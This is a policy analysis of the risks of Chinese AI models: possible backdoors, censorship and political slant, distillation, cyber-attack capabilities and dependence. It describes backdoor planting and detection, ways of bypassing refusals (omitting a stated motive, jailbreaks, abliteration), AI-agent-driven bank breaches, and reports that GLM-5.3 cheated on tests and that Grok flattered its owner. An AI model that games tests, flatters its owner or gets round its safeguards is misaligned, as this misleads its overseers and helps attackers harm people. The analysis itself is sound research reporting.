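DeepSeek-R1's tendency to write less secure code when a prompt contains words such as "Uyghurs" is not good evidence of a backdoor, which has to be deliberate. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, and that the model came to associate such words with bad things, including bad code. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject worsens a model's behaviour on others. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation and says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

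The pattern would also make little sense as sabotage. R1 already wrote vulnerable code in about one response in five. The Tibet prompt added roughly eight flawed responses per hundred, and an attacker could not predict which ones. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, which would quickly draw attention to the trigger.

If a Uyghur group's website leaked its members' names, the harm would be the same whether or not DeepSeek intended the flaw. CrowdStrike sensibly advises companies to test coding assistants in the setting where they will use them. Accidental flaws call for better testing of this kind, but if the flaws were deliberate, there would be reason to stop trusting the developer altogether. Representative Darin LaHood, who sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, told Politico that the research showed the Communist Party would "use any tool at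 its disposal" against the United States. Uren judged that the technical findings did not entirely justify his claim, and CrowdStrike's explanation does not support it either.

### Evidence from other released Chinese models

Haselhorst and colleagues applied their comparison of activations to two models from Chinese companies, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Prompts about subjects that are politically sensitive in China produced a clear signal in Qwen and a faint one in DeepSeek, both weaker than in any of the models with planted backdoors. The researchers linked the signal to the later stages of each model's training but said they could not tell whether anyone had installed the behaviour deliberately. A tendency to avoid certain political subjects would be enough to explain the signal.

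Neither this study nor CrowdStrike's reports a planted backdoor in a released Chinese model. Researchers created the backdoors in the detection experiments for testing. Chinese models could still contain backdoors, since the tests covered few models and could easily miss a well-hidden backdoor. Without a reported case, officials who want to restrict the models on this ground have to argue from what a developer could do, as they did with Kaspersky.

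A working trigger in a Chinese model would not show who put it there. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an outsider can plant a backdoor by publishing web pages that a developer later uses as training data, and that a developer can include harmful data by accident. Someone may also have altered a copy of the model after its release. Investigators would first need to check the file's digital fingerprint to confirm that the trigger works in the developer's official version, and then consider who benefits from the behaviour. An agent that sent passwords to a server controlled by Chinese intelligence would be far more incriminating than one that wrote careless code.

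Once someone finds such a trigger, their claim that the model has a backdoor will be unusually easy to check. A government that accuses a Chinese company of passing data to Beijing may have to withhold its evidence to protect its sources. But if it found a trigger in published weights, it could publish the trigger, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power could test it.

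## Measuring censorship and political slant

Political slant is a systematic tendency to refuse, omit or reframe answers in favour of a government or ideology. It is easier to demonstrate than a backdoor, because anyone can ask a Chinese model about Tiananmen Square and compare its answer with an American model's. It is harder to establish how far the slant extends, whether it persists when another company builds on the model, and whether it changes what anyone believes.

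### What a user can notice

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. An answer to a question about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and praised the government for managing the internet lawfully.

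| Form | Example | Can the user notice it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to discuss Tiananmen Square | Yes, at once |
| False statement | Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist | Only by knowing or checking the facts |
| Omission | An account of internet censorship without the Great Firewall | Rarely, because the answer looks complete |
| Framing | Wording that implies Taiwan is part of China, in a text about something else | Rarely, because the wording looks neutral |

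A refusal is the least harmful form of censorship because the user knows to look elsewhere. It is also the easiest to count, but a test that counts only refusals can rate a model that repeats the official line as less censored than one that declines to answer.

Chinese developers seem to be moving away from refusals. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a test by the evaluation company Vals AI, found that DeepSeek's latest model still often refuses political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely do and often endorse official positions instead. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports a similar change in models that interpret images.

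In *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report, Colville, Yang and colleagues call this "information guidance", after the Communist Party's own term for steering public opinion. The China Media Project had earlier asked DeepSeek's R1 in Chinese how many children died in badly built schools in the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake. R1's answer followed the official treatment of the disaster. Propaganda directives had told the media not to dwell on causes or responsibility.

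### From China's content rules to the weights

In 2023 the Chinese government issued interim measures on generative AI services. According to Pan and Xu, Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. The ban on harming the nation's image could cover almost any embarrassing fact. Before launch, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The regulator also audits how models answer politically sensitive questions.

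A company can comply by putting a filter on its servers that blocks certain questions or deletes certain answers, but someone who downloads the weights does not get that filter. The measures also require companies to use lawful training data and to prevent illegal content through screening and retraining. Retraining changes the weights, so if the company publishes them, every copy used abroad will have the restriction too.

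DeepSeek's R1 is the best documented case. *R1dacted* (2025) studied censorship in copies of the model that users run themselves, and collected about 10,000 English prompts that reliably trigger the censorship.

State influence can also reach a model's weights without any rule about AI, because developers train models on text from the internet. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3.1 million documents in a large public training dataset, or 1.64% of its Chinese-language portion, overlapped with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches were on known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove most of them by blocking those sites.

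Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an American model, extra training on scripted articles to test whether such text affects a model's answers. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect.

It is hard to say how much of a Chinese model's slant results from the 2023 measures. Pan and Xu found that the gap between Chinese and other models narrowed on less sensitive questions, which suggests that general differences in quality or culture do not explain it. A version of ChatGLM that predated the measures also refused far less often than later Chinese models. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the difference.

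### How researchers measure slant

A model that refuses to help organise a protest in China may be cautious about protests in general. To check, testers ask paired questions that differ only in the country. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) tested ten models this way. The Chinese models refused the same request substantially more often when it concerned China than a foreign or fictional place.

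Liu and colleagues also varied the purpose of the requests. Requests to mobilise people were refused more often than requests that only expressed an opinion, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government. An ordinary safety rule would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Earlier research found the same pattern in Chinese social media censorship, which tolerates some criticism but suppresses posts that could draw crowds.

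Testers also need to repeat each question because a model's answers vary. Pan and Xu asked each one in 100 separate conversations. Testers usually also ask in several languages and include models from other countries for comparison.

Researchers then have to score the answers. A program can find refusals by searching for stock phrases, but only a human or another language model can spot omissions and framing. Model judges are cheaper and can agree closely with human ones, but both need a standard, and some standards are debatable. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) includes among its false claims the statement that Taiwan is part of China. That is one side's position in a dispute over sovereignty, and is not false in the way the claim about Liu Xiaobo is. Ozerov counts an answer as pro-China if it portrays the government positively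 from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, so an accurate statement about falling poverty might raise a model's score.

Technical choices also affect the results, so a single percentage for "censorship" means little unless the reader knows how refusals were counted and which answers were allowed. Ozerov's published results let readers treat a refusal as neutral, treat it as fully pro-China, or exclude it. When Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no, the results changed, sometimes substantially, and the models reasoned more about which answer the tester expected.

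### What the tests found

According to NIST, CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The ratio alone does not show how often this happened, and the rate could be low even for DeepSeek's models.

CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking measured the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that the model's answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, much the same as for DeepSeek's R1-0528, but 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since its DeepSeek report, so the scores in the two reports are not comparable.

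These are the latest government figures. CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no censorship results, although all three models are more capable than the ones CAISI tested for slant.

Several other studies found that censorship varied with the language of the question. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the conversation when asked the same questions in Chinese. GLM-Z1, an older Z.ai model, refused to discuss Tiananmen or Hong Kong in Chinese. It evidently had the information, since it gave accurate, detailed answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen.

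Testing only in English would therefore miss much of the slant, although some chatbots' English answers are censored too. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots gave almost the same censored answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. The five chatbots Lin and Sadeghi tested failed to give accurate information 60% of the time across English and Mandarin prompts about Beijing's false narratives. Chatbot companies can add filters in any language, which may explain part of the difference between these results and those from tests of weights. The choice of questions probably matters too, because an audit built around false claims is designed to find failures.

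By autumn 2026, the Chinese models varied widely in how they answered politically sensitive questions. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the German AI company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and judged only 17% to 41% of their answers balanced. Aleph Alpha is in the same business as the companies it tested. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Alibaba's Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. But when Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations and others.

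Ozerov tested 25 current and older models. DeepSeek's R1 leaned furthest towards Beijing and xAI's Grok 4.7 the least, but the Chinese and other models overlapped in the middle. The Chinese models generally showed less slant when told that a US company was using them. A model's nationality is therefore a reasonable first indication of its slant, but testing the model is much more reliable.

The slant sometimes extends to other countries' affairs. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* describes DeepSeek's answers about Estonia as fairly neutral on 1991 and 2007 but more ideological and evasive on recent events. DeepSeek's answer about the killings in Bucha, Ukraine, included an unprompted claim that China had "consistently supported peace and dialogue", according to CEPA, a think tank. A separate audit that CEPA cites, which used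 only seven questions, found that DeepSeek's answers about the war were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian but included some Kremlin claims in Russian.

### Whether slant passes to derivative models

Many Americans will use Chinese models only through derivatives. In July 2026 CTGT, a San Francisco company that customises models for banks and other regulated businesses, reported an experiment testing whether censorship spreads through distillation. It trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, an American open-weight model, on finance problems with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher.

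CTGT then compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt about China and a control prompt about a similar subject elsewhere. One pair, for example, covered the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, both famines under communist governments. CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, writes in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* that four AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 100, and that their scores correlated closely (0.948) with 96 human scores. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the China and control prompts differed by an average of 45 points. For every student model, this difference was within one point of what it had been before training.

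In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) presented this as undercutting one of the US government's main concerns. The headline goes too far because CTGT did not remove any censorship. It tested whether censorship would spread to GPT-OSS, which did not have DeepSeek's censorship to begin with.

Albergotti notes that the experiment covered only one pairing of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to spread. CTGT also has a commercial interest in distillation, although it says the models it sells do not use Chinese ones. It has published its prompts and code, so others can repeat the test.

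The training data is another limitation. It contained nothing sensitive about China, and some readers of CTGT's post objected that finance problems were unlikely to teach a model to censor history. CTGT replied that it wanted to test a realistic business use and had expected this result. The dataset was also small, with 220 training prompts and fewer than 200 examples in each of two training sets, according to a passage one reader quoted from CTGT's write-up. A larger dataset might have had more effect.

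CTGT still had a reason to run the test. In 2025 researchers showed that a teacher model that liked owls could pass this preference to a student through lists of numbers that never mentioned owls. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, occurred only when teacher and student came from the same family of models. CTGT expected no transfer because DeepSeek and GPT-OSS come from different families. The company plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Chinese student next, where the risk should be greater.

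*Imprinting* (2026) gives more reason for caution, because it reports that distillation can shift a student model's behaviour even when the training data contains no harmful requests or refusals. The study prepared some teacher models to accept harmful requests and others to avoid them, then had them answer science and mathematics questions drawn from a set of 16,364. It trained the student models only on correct answers. The study examined attitudes to harm rather than politics, but it used far more data than CTGT.

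Companies can try to filter a teacher model's preferences out of the training text, but filters miss some traces. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) screened text for mentions of a teacher's favourite animal. A larger model then found references to the animal in 0.29% of the text that passed, compared with 0.09% when the teacher had no such preference.

Slant can spread from one model to another when the training data is broad. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that found R1's censorship in the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from it. DeepSeek chose that training data, which may well have included political answers. A bank that trains a model only on finance exercises generated by a Chinese model is much less likely to pick up slant than a company that trains on the Chinese model's general conversation.

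A product built directly on Chinese weights, such as Cursor's coding model, starts with whatever slant they contain. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen leaned less towards Beijing, but the original slant could still "creep out". Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including products built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official guidance. Developers had also released versions of DeepSeek altered to stop it refusing questions. These versions answered more questions but kept the slant.

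A Swedish government agency that counters foreign influence funded Colville and colleagues' qualitative study. The study shows that slant can survive retraining, but it does not reliably estimate how often. The maker of a derivative model can check whether slant survived in it by running the same paired questions on the original and the finished product.

### Whether slanted answers change opinions

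CTGT's founder told Albergotti that some US officials fear widespread use of Chinese models could gradually bring American society closer to Beijing's worldview. This would require people to ask the models about politics, or at least use them for work that touches on it, and then accept the slanted answers.

Experiments show that AI can change people's opinions. In 2023 Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and it affected both what they wrote and the views they gave in a survey afterwards. This experiment is the closest parallel to slant in everyday work, because the participants had not asked the assistant for an opinion.

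In a much larger set of experiments, published in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk to AI models about political issues. The models could shift people's opinions, and they became more persuasive when researchers trained or instructed them to persuade. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Neither study measured the effect of the answers a Chinese model gives by default. Waight and colleagues cite persuasion research to explain why slant matters, but their six studies measured models' answers, not readers' opinions. An experiment in which a model argues about one issue differs greatly from everyday life in a country where people mostly use models to write emails and code, and also read newspapers and use other chatbots.

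The evidence supports the claim that slanted models could influence opinion, but not that Chinese models are doing so in the United States. A small effect on many people could still matter, and it would be hard to detect from outside. The US Supreme Court avoided a similar question about TikTok by basing its decision on concerns about data collection.

The risk may be greater outside the United States. Users who ask in Chinese get more slanted answers than those who ask in English, which affects Taiwan and Chinese communities abroad more than most Americans. Colville and colleagues also describe cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates in which local organisations adapted Chinese models to censor human rights content or promote narrower definitions of rights. These adaptations added to whatever slant the models already had.

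### Coding, customer service and American models

A customer service bot that tracks parcels rarely needs to discuss politically sensitive topics such as Tiananmen Square. Ozerov found that Chinese models typically refused less and leaned less towards Beijing when they ran inside software for coding agents. CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote less secure code after prompts about Tibet, but this concerns quality more than propaganda.

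Slant matters more when a model summarises news, translates, writes teaching material or analyses China. CTGT's founder gave the example of a financial firm asking how risky the Chinese property market is. Ozerov found that in some routine tasks, models inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. A company that doesn't review the text could publish this wording under its own name. OpenAI's latest image model did the same, so avoiding Chinese models would not solve the problem.

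A model that sorts or scores material is even harder to check, because it may produce only a label or a number. Ozerov found that some models designed for these tasks assigned high probabilities to pro-China positions. If a platform used one to screen posts, people whose posts it rejected might never see an answer they could object to.

American models also have political slants, including some that favour Beijing. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, according to a Fortune article on research by Waight and colleagues (Osmonbekov 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*). Ozerov found the same tendency in most of the models tested, though the gap between languages was much larger in the Chinese models. The likely cause is the training data, which American and Chinese developers take partly from the same websites.

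Grok is the clearest example of an American model that favours its owner. In November 2025, Uren noted that Grok's answers had rated Elon Musk, who controls its developer, xAI, as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ. Uren wondered what this flattery implied about Grok's answers on subjects where the truth would hurt Musk's interests. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI also acknowledged a change to Grok's software that had steered it towards a particular political topic.

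The Chinese case differs because the pressure comes from the state. xAI is free to remove Grok's flattery if users or journalists object, but a Chinese company would break the law at home if it let its public chatbot discuss Tiananmen freely. This is partly reversed for downloaded weights, because an American company can retrain its own copy of Qwen but has to accept whatever xAI does to the hosted version of Grok.

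## Judging the risks of misuse, dependence and copied capabilities

Data leaks, backdoors and political slant mostly harm the people who use a model or rely on its output. Supporters of restriction also give three reasons that have little to do with users' safety. Criminals and spies can use Chinese models to attack Americans, American companies may become dependent on a supplier that Beijing can cut off, and Chinese developers allegedly built their models by copying American ones. Each of these could be a serious problem, but whether it justifies barring American companies from running Chinese models depends on whether the problem comes from the models' origin and whether it would shrink if Americans stopped using them.

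### How well Chinese models can hack

In July 2026 CAISI tested how well Z.ai's GLM-5.2 could attack software. One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The model earns points for each level of control it gains, from crashing the software to running any code an attacker chooses.

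GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the points, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Across all its hacking tests, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, an American model about four months older.

ExploitBench gives the model the patch, so it doesn't measure whether the model can find unknown flaws. But real attackers also study patches to locate flaws, then attack machines that haven't been updated.

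Two weeks later UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored about 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's slightly lower figure for GLM-5.2 earlier that month suggests that gaps of two or three points mean little. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in an average of 20 tasks.

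The testers also told Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best models did so in six or seven. The network had no defenders and setting off alerts carried no penalty, so a company with a competent security team would be a much harder target. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

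In both sets of capability tests, the American models ran with their developers' outer filters switched off. The scores therefore compare what the models can do. With those filters on, a paying customer would get less help from the American models.

By mid-August Z.ai had launched a stronger model, GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then published them under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits without human help. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, so their findings need some outside support, and there is a fair amount. CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks so far, and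 Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The security company Irregular also saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multi-stage attacks. But in other tests the model broke its instructions and cheated to reach some correct answers, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A benchmark score can overstate a model's skill if nobody checks how the model reached its answers.

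The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee concluded that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. They are right about building exploits, where GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview within about five months. But on a broader index of cyber skills, GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

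The exact lag probably matters less than the chairmen suggest. Ordinary criminals could never use Mythos Preview, so the relevant comparison is with the best model they could already get to help them.

### Why safeguards on open weights are weak

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests in which CAISI stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (wordings that people use to get around a model's refusals). But it did not refuse any of ten exploit-building tasks that came without a stated criminal purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test either. A hacker can therefore get help by leaving out the motive. It is hard to train a model to refuse such requests without also turning away security engineers, who build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is.

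CAISI found a similar weakness in biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. The test did not measure whether the answers were accurate.

These results are a minimum because CAISI used only prompts. Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model or use "abliteration", a technique that suppresses the internal signals behind its refusals. The House committees estimate that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Removing them may not even be necessary, since Fasano and colleagues bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their normal protections.

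American companies keep their strongest models on their own servers, where they can filter requests and close suspicious accounts. Nobody can do either when a criminal runs a model on their own machine, wherever its developer is based, so an American open-weight model with GLM-5.3's skills would be just as dangerous. Misuse looks like a Chinese problem at the moment because the open-weight models that are best at hacking are Chinese.

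### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, a hacker stole data from several South Korean financial companies. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that the breaches, at seven or more institutions, exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people, including their names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing histories. The House committees call the case an "early warning" for the United States.

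CrowdStrike traced the attacks to an internet address and found the attacker's files in folders that anyone could open. The attacker had used ARTEX, a free Chinese tool whose AI agents look for security gaps and try to break in. Its developer meant it for companies testing their own defences. ARTEX needs a language model to direct it, and the attacker mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash (Coker, 2026, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*). The attacker also ran Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents.

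The reports that a DeepSeek model was involved are therefore well founded, but it was one of several Chinese and American tools used. Although the files show which model ARTEX used, they don't establish that the attack would have failed with another one, and the attacker evidently had others available.

CrowdStrike thought the attacker likely reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller of API access, according to a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026). If so, the model probably did not run on the attacker's own computer, and the case is a poor example of someone downloading weights and stripping out the safeguards. The reseller could also have cut the attacker off, as could DeepSeek if the reseller passed the requests on to DeepSeek's own servers.

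There is also no public evidence that the Chinese government was behind the thefts. CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, and did not link the attacks to any known hacking group. In one chat the user asked for a CV for a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* that a date of birth given earlier did not match that age. When Reuters rang a phone number from the files, the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter.

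The developer of ARTEX responded by ending public releases and support, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). This could not remove the copies people already had. At the end of October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a second, more worrying case, in which spies used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The China-linked group targeted more than 200 organisations and broke into and operated inside at least nine of them, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026).

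### What a domestic ban would do about misuse

A South Korean ban on DeepSeek would not have protected the banks. The attacker was probably in China and was already committing serious crimes, so breaking one more Korean law would hardly have been a deterrent. An American ban would likewise stop DoorDash and hospitals from using the model, but would not stop a thief in Guangdong from using it against them.

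A ban might inconvenience criminals somewhat. American websites would stop offering the weights of Chinese models, and American cloud companies would stop hosting the models, so an attacker would have to find a host or reseller elsewhere. But the South Korean attacker seems to have found a reseller easily, and state-backed hackers have their own computers. Governments could get most of this benefit by requiring cloud companies to check their customers and watch for attacks, whichever model the customer runs.

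A ban would also take a useful tool away from defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff who used GLM 5.2 to investigate a break-in. Fasano and colleagues are alarmed by GLM-5.3 but agree that its skills can help people secure their own systems. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that South Korea's financial authorities responded to the breaches by considering looser rules on network separation, so that banks could use more AI in their defences.

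A model's origin does matter in one way, because Washington can press an American developer to delay a release or keep a dangerous model on its own servers, but has no such influence over Z.ai. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that Chinese developers have some concern about the danger. Persuading them to wait longer would take diplomacy, since a rule about what Americans may download would not do it.

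### How dependence could arise

The House committees argue that China is using cheap models to make other countries rely on it. They cite an instruction from China's cabinet, the State Council, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a Chinese state academy said the approach combines "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and stay in business with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. American developers struggle to match Chinese prices.

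On this view, the developers have already begun to exploit the dependence and will continue to do so. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models.

There is reasonable evidence for a state strategy, though state support is not the only thing keeping these companies going. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of about $7 billion, and by July it was worth $65 billion, according to CAISI. Its revenue had doubled every year since 2022, to $105 million in 2025. Investors who pay that much presumably expect profits, and a company can give its product away to win customers without any instruction from Beijing. GLM-5.3's MIT licence lets companies of any size use and sell the model, so not all the licences are getting stricter.

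How much power this gives China depends on how a company uses the model.

| What the developer or Beijing could do | Effect on a company that uses the developer's API | Effect on a company that runs downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off foreign customers | Its product fails until it switches to another model | None |
| Raise the price of access | It pays more or leaves | None; it pays only for computing |
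| Tighten the licence | It accepts the new terms or leaves | The new terms would normally cover only later versions |
| Stop publishing new versions | It depends on whether the developer still sells access | It keeps the old model and gradually falls behind |

Unlike Kaspersky's software, a downloaded model keeps working without its maker. The low price also creates less risk of dependence than it seems to, because users who run the model themselves pay only for computing, and Beijing cannot raise that cost.

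Being stuck with an old model would hurt some users more than others. A parcel-tracking bot could run on the same weights for years, but the maker of a coding tool might soon lose customers and have to replace its model, because its rivals bring out better ones every few months.

The argument is more convincing for the American industry as a whole than for any one company. If free Chinese models take most of the market, American firms may see little point in spending large sums on open-weight models. If Beijing then stopped the releases, there might be no comparable model from anyone else, and building one would take time. A company could not protect itself by using Qwen, Kimi and GLM side by side, because one order from Beijing could halt all three. The risk here does come from the models' origin, because if an American developer stopped publishing its weights, its competitors would not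 have to stop at the same time.

A ban would end the dependence, but it would immediately impose on everyone the loss that Beijing might impose later. A ban on use would also take away the models Americans had already downloaded, which a Chinese export limit would not. This could still be worthwhile if the eventual loss was likely to be much larger, but most companies can replace a model far more easily than rural carriers could replace Huawei's radios.

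Two of the committees' recommendations, building an American alternative and finding out which models companies are running, deal with dependence more directly. A government could also require power companies and hospitals to keep a tested substitute for any model they rely on, which would also protect them if an American supplier failed.

### What the distillation advisory alleges

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused Chinese companies of copying American models on a huge scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but say these companies got their training data by breaking the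 American developers' terms of use.

American developers restrict access from China, so the companies allegedly sent their requests through cloud providers, services that combine many models behind one API, and unofficial resellers known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When an American company blocked one path, software switched to another. The companies collected the models' step-by-step reasoning as well as their answers, because the reasoning makes better training material. They also checked the quality of the responses in case the American developer had tampered with them.

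According to the agencies, the six companies together extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) through millions of requests, starting in late 2024 or earlier. The agencies think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this, which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed it.

Many of the allegations are specific. The advisory lists twelve American models that it says DeepSeek copied and nine kinds of ability it wanted, including legal work and agentic skills. It accuses Moonshot of using data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Claude Code into believing that it was a MiniMax product. These details suggest that the agencies, or the American companies that informed them, had seen records of the requests.

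Other details in the advisory raise doubts. It says that DeepSeek copied the twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the twelve include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. DeepSeek had published the original R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or may have got the end date wrong. The advisory's list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for anyone to use, so Moonshot did not need a disguised account to learn from it.

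These slips don't refute the main allegation, but they are a reason to be careful with the boldest claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. The agencies infer this from the campaigns' size and sophistication. A few billion tokens would be a tiny share of the trillions used to train a leading model, but a small amount of good data can still matter a great deal late in training, when a model learns to reason or use tools. The size of the campaigns therefore doesn't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without them.

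### Why copying calls for a different remedy

The complaint about copying is that it is an unfair gain, and copying does not itself make a model less safe for its users. If Moonshot had paid Anthropic for every answer and had permission to train on them, Kimi K3 could have ended up with exactly the same weights, and a hospital that ran it would face the same risks. A Chinese developer that had never copied anyone could still plant a backdoor. Copying harms the American developers, who paid for the research and now compete with cheaper products built partly on their work, and it harms the United States if it loses its lead.

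Copying affects safety indirectly, because it can move dangerous skills from a guarded server into a file that anyone can download, and the copier need not reproduce the original's safeguards. The agencies say that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, shortly before it launched GLM-5.3. Whether this made GLM-5.3 better at hacking is unclear. If it did, the time to prevent the harm was while Z.ai was collecting the data, because attackers abroad can use the finished model regardless of American law.

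The advisory's three main recommendations concern that earlier stage and are addressed to American AI companies. None requires anyone to stop using a Chinese model. The advisory tells the companies to look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use the maximum allowance, and to share what they find with one another and with cloud providers. It also suggests subtly altering the answers they give to suspected copiers, to make the data less useful.

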